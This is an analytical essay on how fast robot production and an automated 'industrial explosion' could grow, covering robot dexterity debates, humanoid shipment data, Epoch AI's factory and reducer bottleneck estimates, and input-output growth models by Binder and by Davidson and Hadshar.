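Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades and cofounded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He expects humanoids to fail for a related reason. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to teach robots by showing them videos of human hands, but that videos don't record how hard the fingers press or what they feel.

Supporters of this approach note that AI learned speech, images and language from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had first worked out which part of the data mattered. Speech recognition, for example, relies on methods that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a sound that listeners need. A robot that learns from video alone gets no information about touch, however much it watches. Fortune (2025) describes touch as one of the most complex systems in the human body.

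Brooks also lists weaknesses in remote demonstrations that his colleague Benjie Holson identified. Operators get no feedback about force at the wrist, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and work with a precision of one to three centimeters. This is enough for folding towels, but Holson has proposed 15 harder challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

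Figure's results show that Brooks was too pessimistic about some of this. A model that learned from data on human behavior did far better in unfamiliar homes. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence also reported that its model had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks after extra training on them. But working with towels, beds and untidy living rooms needs little force or touch, so Figure's success doesn't refute the main argument. Brooks also has a stake in the debate, because his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

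Binder thinks it is a mistake to judge robots against human hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories require nimble fingers today because engineers designed the processes around people. In a factory designed for machines, a drill could be built into the robot's arm, so the robot wouldn't need a hand to hold it. The prosthesis example overstates a little what robots could do, since the wearer can feel the pull of the cable that works the hook and may have a second, healthy hand. But it does show that a clever operator can do a great deal with a simple gripper.

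Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks doubts that a humanoid could do every manual job without changes to the workplace. An industrial explosion doesn't require such a humanoid, but it does require machines that can run mines, steelworks and robot factories, and engineers can design those sites around simple grippers. Dexterous hands matter more if people are in a hurry. The first robots in AI 2027, for example, would have to work with equipment and parts made for human fingers.

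Durability is a more practical worry. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong enough and last long enough for real industrial work, so most factory robots still use suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Human hands heal and last for decades. Humanoids must also carry their own batteries, which usually run down within a few hours.

These faults raise the cost of robot labor but may not make it uneconomic. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a single worker who costs $30 an hour. If it worked at half a person's speed and spent half its time charging or under repair, it would still pay for itself in about 24 weeks. It would be a bad investment only if it wore out within months. Repairs are a harder problem, because if people have to do them, the number of technicians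 will have to grow with the number of robots.

### New parts need physical tests

Inference Magazine considers how quickly AI could invent better robot hands, if they turn out to be necessary, by looking at the work of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's robotics program covers the main weaknesses of today's robots.

Three teams are working on a sense of touch for robots. One has a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an artificial skin. The second detects pressure from changes in voltage across a material, and the third detects it from changes in a magnetic field.

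Other teams want to replace the electric motor, which is weak for its weight, slow to react and hard to make small. One team has stacked layers of material with liquid droplets and electrodes between them. A current squeezes the droplets and makes the stack grip, which could suit finger joints. Another team has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but needs a very high voltage, which they are trying to reduce. Other projects aim to replace gearboxes with magnets or have several joints share one gearbox.

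AI could help with all of this by suggesting promising materials, or by arranging sensors so that the skin stays flexible and the wiring stays simple. But a model of a new material needs measurements from real samples, and a simulation is a poor guide to whether an artificial skin will survive a month of heavy use. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them.

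The number of rounds of design and testing matters more than the speed of thinking. A hypothetical artificial muscle takes ten rounds to perfect. In each round, engineers spend four weeks on the design, two on making a sample and four on wearing it out, so the project takes 100 weeks. An AI that designed instantly but no better than the engineers would cut this to 60 weeks. If its designs were also good enough to need only three rounds, the project would take 18 weeks.

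Labs can shorten the work further by testing many samples at once, if they have the equipment and staff. So a superintelligence might develop better robot hands in months or a few years, where human engineers would need decades. An AI no better than a human engineer would save much less time.

This estimate depends heavily on how well computers can simulate friction, fatigue and wear. If simulations became good enough to replace most tests, hardware research would become the kind of problem AI is already good at. But researchers would need many physical measurements to check that a simulation was that good.

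### Robots at paid work

Commercial work is a better test of usefulness than a benchmark, because the robot has to keep working all day. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described two trials of its π0.6 model with other companies. A laundry robot at a cleaner's ran by itself 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

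The packing robot handled an item every 22 seconds. To judge whether it is worth buying, an employer would also need to know how fast a person packs the same items, how many mistakes the robot and the person each make, and what each costs per hour.

If a laundry robot needs help 8% of the time, one person can look after 12 robots at most, and fewer in practice because two may get stuck at once. If it needed help only 1% of the time, the limit would be 100. Small gains in reliability therefore save a lot of labor. They matter even more in long jobs. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without an error only 36% of the time.

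In October, Physical Intelligence began to let other companies adapt its models to their own robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes early users in several countries. One of them, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that scoops up material and fills a dump truck with nobody in the loader's cab. The loader is the kind of machine Binder has in mind, a powerful one that mainly lacked a driver. Another company, Almond, wants its two-armed robot to build copies of itself. After four days of training, the robot could smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

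By late October, Physical Intelligence had no revenue but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). The company warns that "real-world robotic applications are not easy."

Its customers all follow much the same procedure of recording demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. Almond spent four days on this, which is quick for industrial automation, but got one robot that could do one job. A pilot as good as the one Binder describes would have read the instructions and started work the same morning.

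## How fast factories could produce robots

Even if a company solved all these problems tomorrow and had a robot that could do most manual work, factories would still have to make it in huge numbers. Billions of people do physical jobs, and the world's factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

Going from 16,000 robots a year to 10 million means multiplying output by 625, or doubling it about 9.3 times. If output doubled every nine months, this would take seven years. Reaching a billion a year would take about 16 doublings, or twelve years. Small differences in the doubling time change these estimates a lot.

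| Yearly production doubles every | Years to 10 million a year | Years to 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 9 months | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| 12 months | 9.3 | 15.9 |
| 24 months | 18.6 | 31.9 |

The most detailed estimate of the pace comes from Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI study, published in April 2026. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the build-up, with no superintelligence directing them and no robots building other robots.

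### Five kinds of robot

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Yearly production doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far haven't needed the robots to do useful work. If the trend continued, it would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which Denain and Rivière call highly speculative.

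They consider quadrupeds a better guide, because companies buy them for real jobs such as inspecting industrial sites and guarding property. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms show that growth can resume later in a product's life. Their production had leveled off for years before China's manufacturing boom set off new growth in the 2010s.

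### Humanoid production in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*), while a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Two other research firms, Counterpoint Research and IDC, counted just over 22,000 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026) and nearly 25,000, respectively. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid, since a few of the machines have wheels instead of legs.

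The most recent figures are from Counterpoint, which counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped between July and September 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. It counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, also according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 54,000. Production would then have doubled about every seven months, only slightly slower than the trend in the Epoch AI study.

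Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, and Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to IDC data reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). About 69% of the robots went to places such as laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier. By Counterpoint's count, 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months.

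Average prices probably show little about how fast any particular robot is getting cheaper. IDC's average fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. But for the whole of 2025, IDC reported about 18,000 robots and $440 million in revenue, according to CGTN (2026), or about $24,000 each. On those figures, the average price has risen since late 2025. The most likely explanation is that the mix of small, cheap robots and full-size ones that customers buy has changed.

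Market forecasters expect fast growth, but far fewer than 10 million robots a year by 2030. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. By September, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, excluding robots that companies build for their own use.

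### Targets and deliveries

Companies plan to make far more robots than they have delivered. In October, Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid in a part of its Fremont factory where it used to build the Model S and Model X. Tesla designed the line to produce a million robots a year and is building another in Texas with a long-term goal of ten million (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). It hasn't disclosed how many robots it has made or how many orders it has.

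Elon Musk expects Tesla to take at least a year to reach 20,000 Optimus robots a week, or about a million a year. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits the whole line. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that other companies will have to wait until late 2027 for their first robots, a delay Musk blamed on the hands, durability and AI. Tesla shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

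Agibot, the Shanghai company that leads the market, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, it shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months. It would need to ship nearly twice that many in the last three months to reach the low end of its target, unless the target includes other kinds of robot. Agibot's production figures agree with Counterpoint's. The company had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and about 5,200 of those shipped in 2025.

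Some targets are realistic. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, first planned to ship 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S industrial robots in 2026 and later raised the target to 5,000. Counterpoint's market shares suggest that UBTECH shipped about 4,100 humanoids of all kinds by the end of September.

### When demand suddenly jumps

A robot that could do most manual work would sell far faster than today's models, so current trends may understate how quickly production could grow. Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a war suddenly made a product much more valuable, and compared how much its production grew each year before and after.

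| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
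| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take a 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold acceleration as the range for the most comparable cases. Quadruped production already grows about 2.3-fold a year, and an acceleration of this size would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, so production would double every five to eight months. Production of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

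The rubber and drone cases fall outside the range. Rubber had the fastest growth, but even with enormous government spending, the United States needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Makers of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in small workshops without proper factories and still reached more than two million drones a year. Humanoids are much more complicated, so their makers probably couldn't do without factories.

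Denain and Rivière imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027. On current trends, factories would by then be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise annual output to between 10 and 30 million humanoids and between 15 and 60 million quadrupeds.

Robot production could grow faster or slower than the comparison suggests. Robots that replaced a large share of manual labor would be worth more than any product in the table, so companies would spend more to produce them. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and few governments do that in peacetime.

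### Building the factories

At the start, the main cause of delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more.

Western companies could save time by converting car plants to make robots. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch a plant in Louisville from gasoline cars to electric ones, and the estimate for US plants in general is 6 to 10 months. Tesla's conversion of a line at Fremont fits this estimate. Musk announced the conversion at the beginning of 2026, and the first production-quality robots came off the line in October. But the estimate covers only the time until a line starts running, and Tesla expects to need at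 least another year to bring the Fremont line up to full speed.

The study bases its estimate of factory space on RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. If it eventually reaches 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, almost the same as a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would have to build the plants, and between 40,000 and 120,000 would have to work in them.

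RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, the same ten million robots would need 12 times as much space. The similarity to car factories suggests that the higher density is possible, but no humanoid maker has demonstrated it. Even so, 120,000 workers is a small number for a world that makes 90 million cars a year, so final assembly is unlikely to stop production from growing.

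### The gears in the joints

Parts are a tighter limit. For each main component, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output by the number one robot needs. This gives the number of robots that factories could make a year if robots used the entire supply.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
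| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors, which measure twisting force | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

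Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not run short even if robot production grew 10-fold or perhaps 100-fold. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

Reducers, the sets of gears between motors and joints, run out first. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and the gears trade speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid in the study has six planetary reducers for joints that carry weight, such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. It also has about a dozen strain wave reducers, which are compact enough for wrists. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and two million cycloidal ones, each enough for 500,000 humanoids.

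Humanoids and quadrupeds use the same gears, so the limit is closer than the table suggests. Even without a jump in demand, the production that the study forecasts by the end of 2027 would require 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, at four for each quadruped. That is slightly more than the world makes now.

More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (the units that move its joints) in each hand. If other makers copied it, the number of reducers in a robot could triple or more, and many would have to be smaller than those most suppliers make today. But robots for warehouses and light manufacturing could manage with simpler hands.

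Suppliers of reducers can expand production. Reducers must be accurate to micrometers, while computer chips must be accurate to nanometers, and reducer makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already taking business from the established Japanese ones by accepting lower profits, and they work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output under current plans to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

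A shortage of magnets could also limit robot production, for political as much as industrial reasons. Most small, powerful motors contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine in ten of these magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for some of them, and Musk said soon afterwards that the rule was affecting Optimus. Western robot makers could therefore run short of magnets even while Chinese makers had plenty.

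### What the study expects by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's final estimates are lower than the wartime comparison alone would suggest. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which would leave only about two years of rapid growth in humanoids and quadrupeds.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable, per year | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
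| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, perhaps 20 million | – |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Making ten million humanoids a year would be an extraordinary industrial achievement, but it would add only modestly to the world's workforce. If each robot lasted three years, the number in use would level off at 30 million. A robot working around the clock at human speed would put in about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so the fleet could do the work of about 125 million people at most. Production would have to be many times higher to replace most physical labor.

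### A billion robots from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd thinks production could reach about a billion robots a year within five years, a hundred times the upper end of Epoch AI's plausible range. Todd calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate and says reaching that rate could take much longer.

The argument for such high demand is that robots could become cheap. When Todd wrote, a humanoid robot cost about $100,000 and companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. The price of solar power has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production. If robots followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in production (about ten doublings) would cut the cost to about $10,000. A robot at that price that worked nonstop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, or less than a dollar with electricity and repairs.

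One reader objected that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and would probably wear out two engines and three transmissions, so the reader estimated that repairs would cost more than twice the price of the machine. But this would raise the hourly cost to only about $1.25, far below wages in rich countries, so the argument about demand still holds.

To estimate supply, Todd uses weight:

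1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of robots would be about 1.7 billion machines.
3. Todd assumes that half of this capacity would be lost in the conversion, which leaves about 840 million robots, or roughly a billion.

The weak step in Todd's estimate is converting cars to robots by weight. Much of a car's weight is sheet steel, which a press can shape in seconds, while much of the work of building a robot goes into dozens of small, precise joints. By Epoch AI's figures, the plants that build 90 million cars a year cover about 900 million square feet. If they all stopped making cars and switched to humanoids, they would make about 80 million a year. Using factory space instead of weight therefore cuts Todd's total by about nine tenths.

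Reducers are another obstacle, because a converted car plant doesn't make them. A billion humanoids of the kind in the Epoch AI study would need six billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times present output. To reach that level in five years, suppliers would have to increase production about 4.6-fold every year. American synthetic rubber production grew at that rate during World War II, but it started from almost nothing, and the product was a bulk chemical. Engineers might avoid the problem by designing robots that need fewer precision gears, but nobody has shown that such robots could do most manual work.

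Some of the gap exists because Todd allows five years and Denain and Rivière allow three. If humanoid production reached 10 million a year and then grew for two more years at Denain and Rivière's wartime rates, it would reach between 120 and 300 million a year. So a few hundred million a year within five years is conceivable if suppliers keep up, but a billion would require faster growth than in nearly all the wartime cases, for longer than most of them lasted.

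Todd's fallback scenario, which doesn't use the car factories, is much slower. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 17 years even if production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years.

A commenter on Todd's newsletter expects about 20 years for a different reason: big factories depend on whole regions of smaller suppliers, and a shortage of one part can stop everything. The commenter compares humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which have many precise moving parts, can cost $3 million each and, the commenter says, are still built by hand. The point about suppliers fits Epoch AI's findings on reducers. The comparison with surgical robots is weaker, because companies shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026 at about a hundredth of that price. But these were mostly simple models, and robots with hands good enough for factory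 work may be closer to the machines the commenter describes.

### If a superintelligence ran the build-up

In an online discussion of Todd's post, another reader expects production of a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. For growth without superintelligence, the reader starts from American combat aircraft. Their production rose roughly tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then about doubled each year. Tenfold growth every year would take robots from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd replied that even the wartime economy didn't keep up that pace for so long.

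In the next step of the forecast, a hypothetical superintelligence has studied decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and SpaceX. In a week it designs a slightly better robot and plans how to convert existing factories, and people carry out the plan in six months. Production reaches a million robots a year, a hundredfold increase. The forecast assumes that the superintelligence directs every level of the work and that governments waive their usual rules. The robots could also be crude, and might wear out after a year or need to stay plugged in.

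As evidence for such speed, the reader points out that some companies already work much faster than others. SpaceX, for example, seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and a superintelligence should have a bigger advantage. Todd agreed that a fivefold speedup sounded plausible, and the original post's guess ranges from twofold to tenfold.

Six months for the first conversion is reasonable, since it matches the fastest times in the Epoch AI study. It is much harder to believe that production could grow another thousandfold in the following six months, which is only enough time for one more round of factory building at the fastest speeds achieved so far. The makers of gears, sensors and motors would have to expand just as fast.

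The one-year forecast also depends on the estimate that people working alone would need five years, which a fivefold speedup cuts to one. That estimate is too optimistic. If production doubled every nine months, people would need twelve years, and a superintelligence working five times as fast would need about two and a half years.

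## How fast an economy could grow once machines build machines

Even in the fastest of these forecasts, people carry out the superintelligence's plans. In an industrial explosion machines do that work too, so the workforce grows along with output instead of limiting it. Davidson and Hadshar, in their 2025 analysis, expect this to happen in three stages:

1. AI-directed human labor. People do the physical work while AI tells each of them what to do next.
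2. Autonomous factories. Robots and other machines take over the physical work, including the work of making more robots.
3. Nanotechnology. Very small machines build a wide range of products, faster than large ones could.

The stages would overlap, and few of the machines would need to look human. Binder expects mostly robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and grippers on wheeled bases. Growth would start from a slow rate, since the world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double.

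### AI-directed human labor

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: each worker becomes about twice as productive, companies run about three times as well, and perhaps twice as many people do manual work.

The figure for workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If performance follows a normal distribution, someone three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best worker in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average. A second study gives 1.9. AI could give other workers that person's know-how through an earpiece, but not their strength, steady hands or motivation, so a doubling of output looks optimistic. The studies could understate the gap if a few workers are many times better than everyone else, though that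 pattern appears mainly in elite office jobs.

For companies, research cited by Davidson and Hadshar suggests that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Binder gives reasons for doubt in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than an average plant from the same inputs. Management, research, information technology and workers' education explain only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Closing that third of the gap would raise an average plant's output by about 15%. A superintelligence might run a plant better than any manager alive, but studies of existing companies can't show by how much. Good companies also tend to have good workers, so multiplying the first two gains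 counts some of the improvement twice.

A doubling of the manual workforce is also too high a figure for a rich country, where moving everyone from remote work into physical jobs would increase that workforce by only about half. Worldwide, manual workers already far outnumber office workers, so the increase would be smaller unless factories also drew people from small farms.

Multiplying the three gains of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.5 gives about a fourfold increase, or less than threefold if the gain for the companies is 15%. Equipment could limit output further. Blast furnaces already run day and night, so better-instructed steelworkers couldn't get ten times as much steel out of them.

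A threefold gain would still be enormous, and it could come quickly because it requires no new kind of machine. Its most important use might be building the first robot factories.

### Why the physical loop starts later

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work. They also expect it to be slower, partly because robot technology improves more slowly than AI. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that robots take one to four years to become twice as efficient. Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen 40% a year, compared with its earlier forecast of 15% to 20%.

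The physical loop also takes longer to complete. A company can train a new AI model in months, but a new robot factory needs a building, machine tools and a supply of parts before it can make its first robot.

On the economy-first route, the robots could come before the better AI. If companies had already put millions of general-purpose robots to work, better AI could improve them through a software update, much as it could turn existing cars into self-driving ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start in any case, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Later, the industrial explosion would speed up AI progress, because the new factories would make more chips.

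### A doubling time from factory accounts

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage by comparing what factories produce with what the factories are worth. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Their article gives these figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since US private companies own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures.) If manufacturers made nothing but new factories and equipment, they would take about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) to produce as much capital as they already have.

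This assumes that the new factories stand idle until the whole set is finished. If each one starts producing as soon as it is ready, the capital grows continuously at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

The estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the manufacturers, and these would also have to double. But Davidson and Hadshar think AI could run the factories well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they settle on roughly a year or less. That figure therefore depends on a large gain from better management, which is also the most doubtful part of the tenfold estimate.

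### Why a five-month payback isn't a five-month doubling

The second method starts with a single robot. A humanoid that cost what one costs today and worked as well as the most productive people would earn back its price in about five months, so it might seem that the number of robots could double every five months.

But the owner can buy a second robot with those earnings only if a factory is ready to make it. Once every robot factory is working at capacity, making more robots requires more factories, and more machine tools, metal and electricity to supply them. Each new robot also needs other capital to work with. The United States has about $34 trillion of productive capital, including public infrastructure, or more than $200,000 for each worker. A $30,000 robot that took one worker's place would need about seven times its price in other capital. And as robots became common, competition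 would drive down what each could earn.

Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years to allow for such obstacles. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are now part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the first. In their main text, they put the initial robot doubling time at about a year, but in the appendix with the calculations they conclude that it is probably "a few years".

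### Binder's input-output model

A better estimate has to include the whole supply chain. Binder does this in the August 2026 article on the industrial explosion, using input-output tables. These tables record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction came within a couple of percentage points.

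Binder combines the tables with a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann. In the textbook version, QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, one table lists how much of each good every activity uses up and another lists how much it produces. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all the activities can expand together without running short of anything. For an economy with a single industry that reinvests all its output, the rate is

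g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents' worth of materials and energy (a), wears out 7 cents' worth of capital (d), and requires a capital stock worth 80 cents (k). That leaves 48 cents for expansion, so the economy grows by 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 60% a year, and doubles in about 14 months.

With hundreds of industries, the same accounts have to balance for every good at once, because more machine tools, for example, are useless without the power to run them. The solution therefore also gives the best mix of industries for growth. That mix has much more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy, and hardly any consumer services.

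In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder models 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 US tables and replaces every worker with machines. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 server, including its share of the data center, does the mental work of about 130. The growth rates in the table are continuous, like the 60% in the example.

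| Assumptions, each row starting from Binder's figures | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants used as much as now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and chips at the central prices | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with plants used as hard as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with every plant running 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |

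An automated economy could grow much faster than today's because it can reinvest nearly everything it produces. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. They would gain little by building many more factories, because there would be nobody to work in them.

Making robots and their chips free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month. Large cost overruns would matter more. Binder's article says that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years if plants keep their present operating hours.

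Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and found rates similar to those for the US. China's rate might be higher, because its factories use more labor and less equipment, but Binder couldn't find reliable data.

Simpler models give slower growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% after machines replace human workers. Output would then double about every two years. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), growth settles at 18% a year once machines can do everything, doubling output about every four years. Binder objects that standard growth models group bulldozers and bridges together as capital. A model that classifies machines by what they help make can shift output toward the ones that build other machines.

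### The first doubling would take longer

An economy could double every year only if it already had the right mix of industries. The United States has far too many shops and too few machine-tool makers to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift from the current mix to the one needed, industry by industry, while requiring that consumption never fall below its present level.

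Machinery and metal production double within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy production grows most slowly, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Nothing else can grow for long without more energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities as a rough measure of the economy's size.

| Conditions | Utilities double after | Quadruple after | Reach eight times after |
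|---|---|---|---|
| Plants used as much as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency use | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Emergency use, half-year construction delay, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | – |

In the first row, the first doubling of the energy supply takes more than four years, and the second takes less than two. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

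If plants run at the emergency level, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Even at 5 million a year, the low end of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030, factories would make 20 million robots in four years. The two studies' estimates for the early stage are therefore roughly the same, though one is based on the supply of gears and the other on national accounts.

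Binder also uses a simple model to show that starting with a much smaller investment would delay the doubling of total output by only about seven years. If investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector that reinvested everything, output would double in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP, it would take about twelve, because the sector would make up most of the difference through its own growth.

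All these periods begin when machines can do every job in industry. Binder assumes that companies have finished the research needed for capable robots, and that the robots cost about as much as expected. Someone who thinks good robot hands are ten years away can accept the calculation and still expect ten years of ordinary growth first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other tasks could keep up with the remaining work for several more doublings.

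### If growth speeds up as it goes

The growth rate stays constant if technology does, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to rise. Twice as many factories make twice as many goods, including the chips to run more AI researchers. If those researchers improve efficiency at all, output more than doubles.

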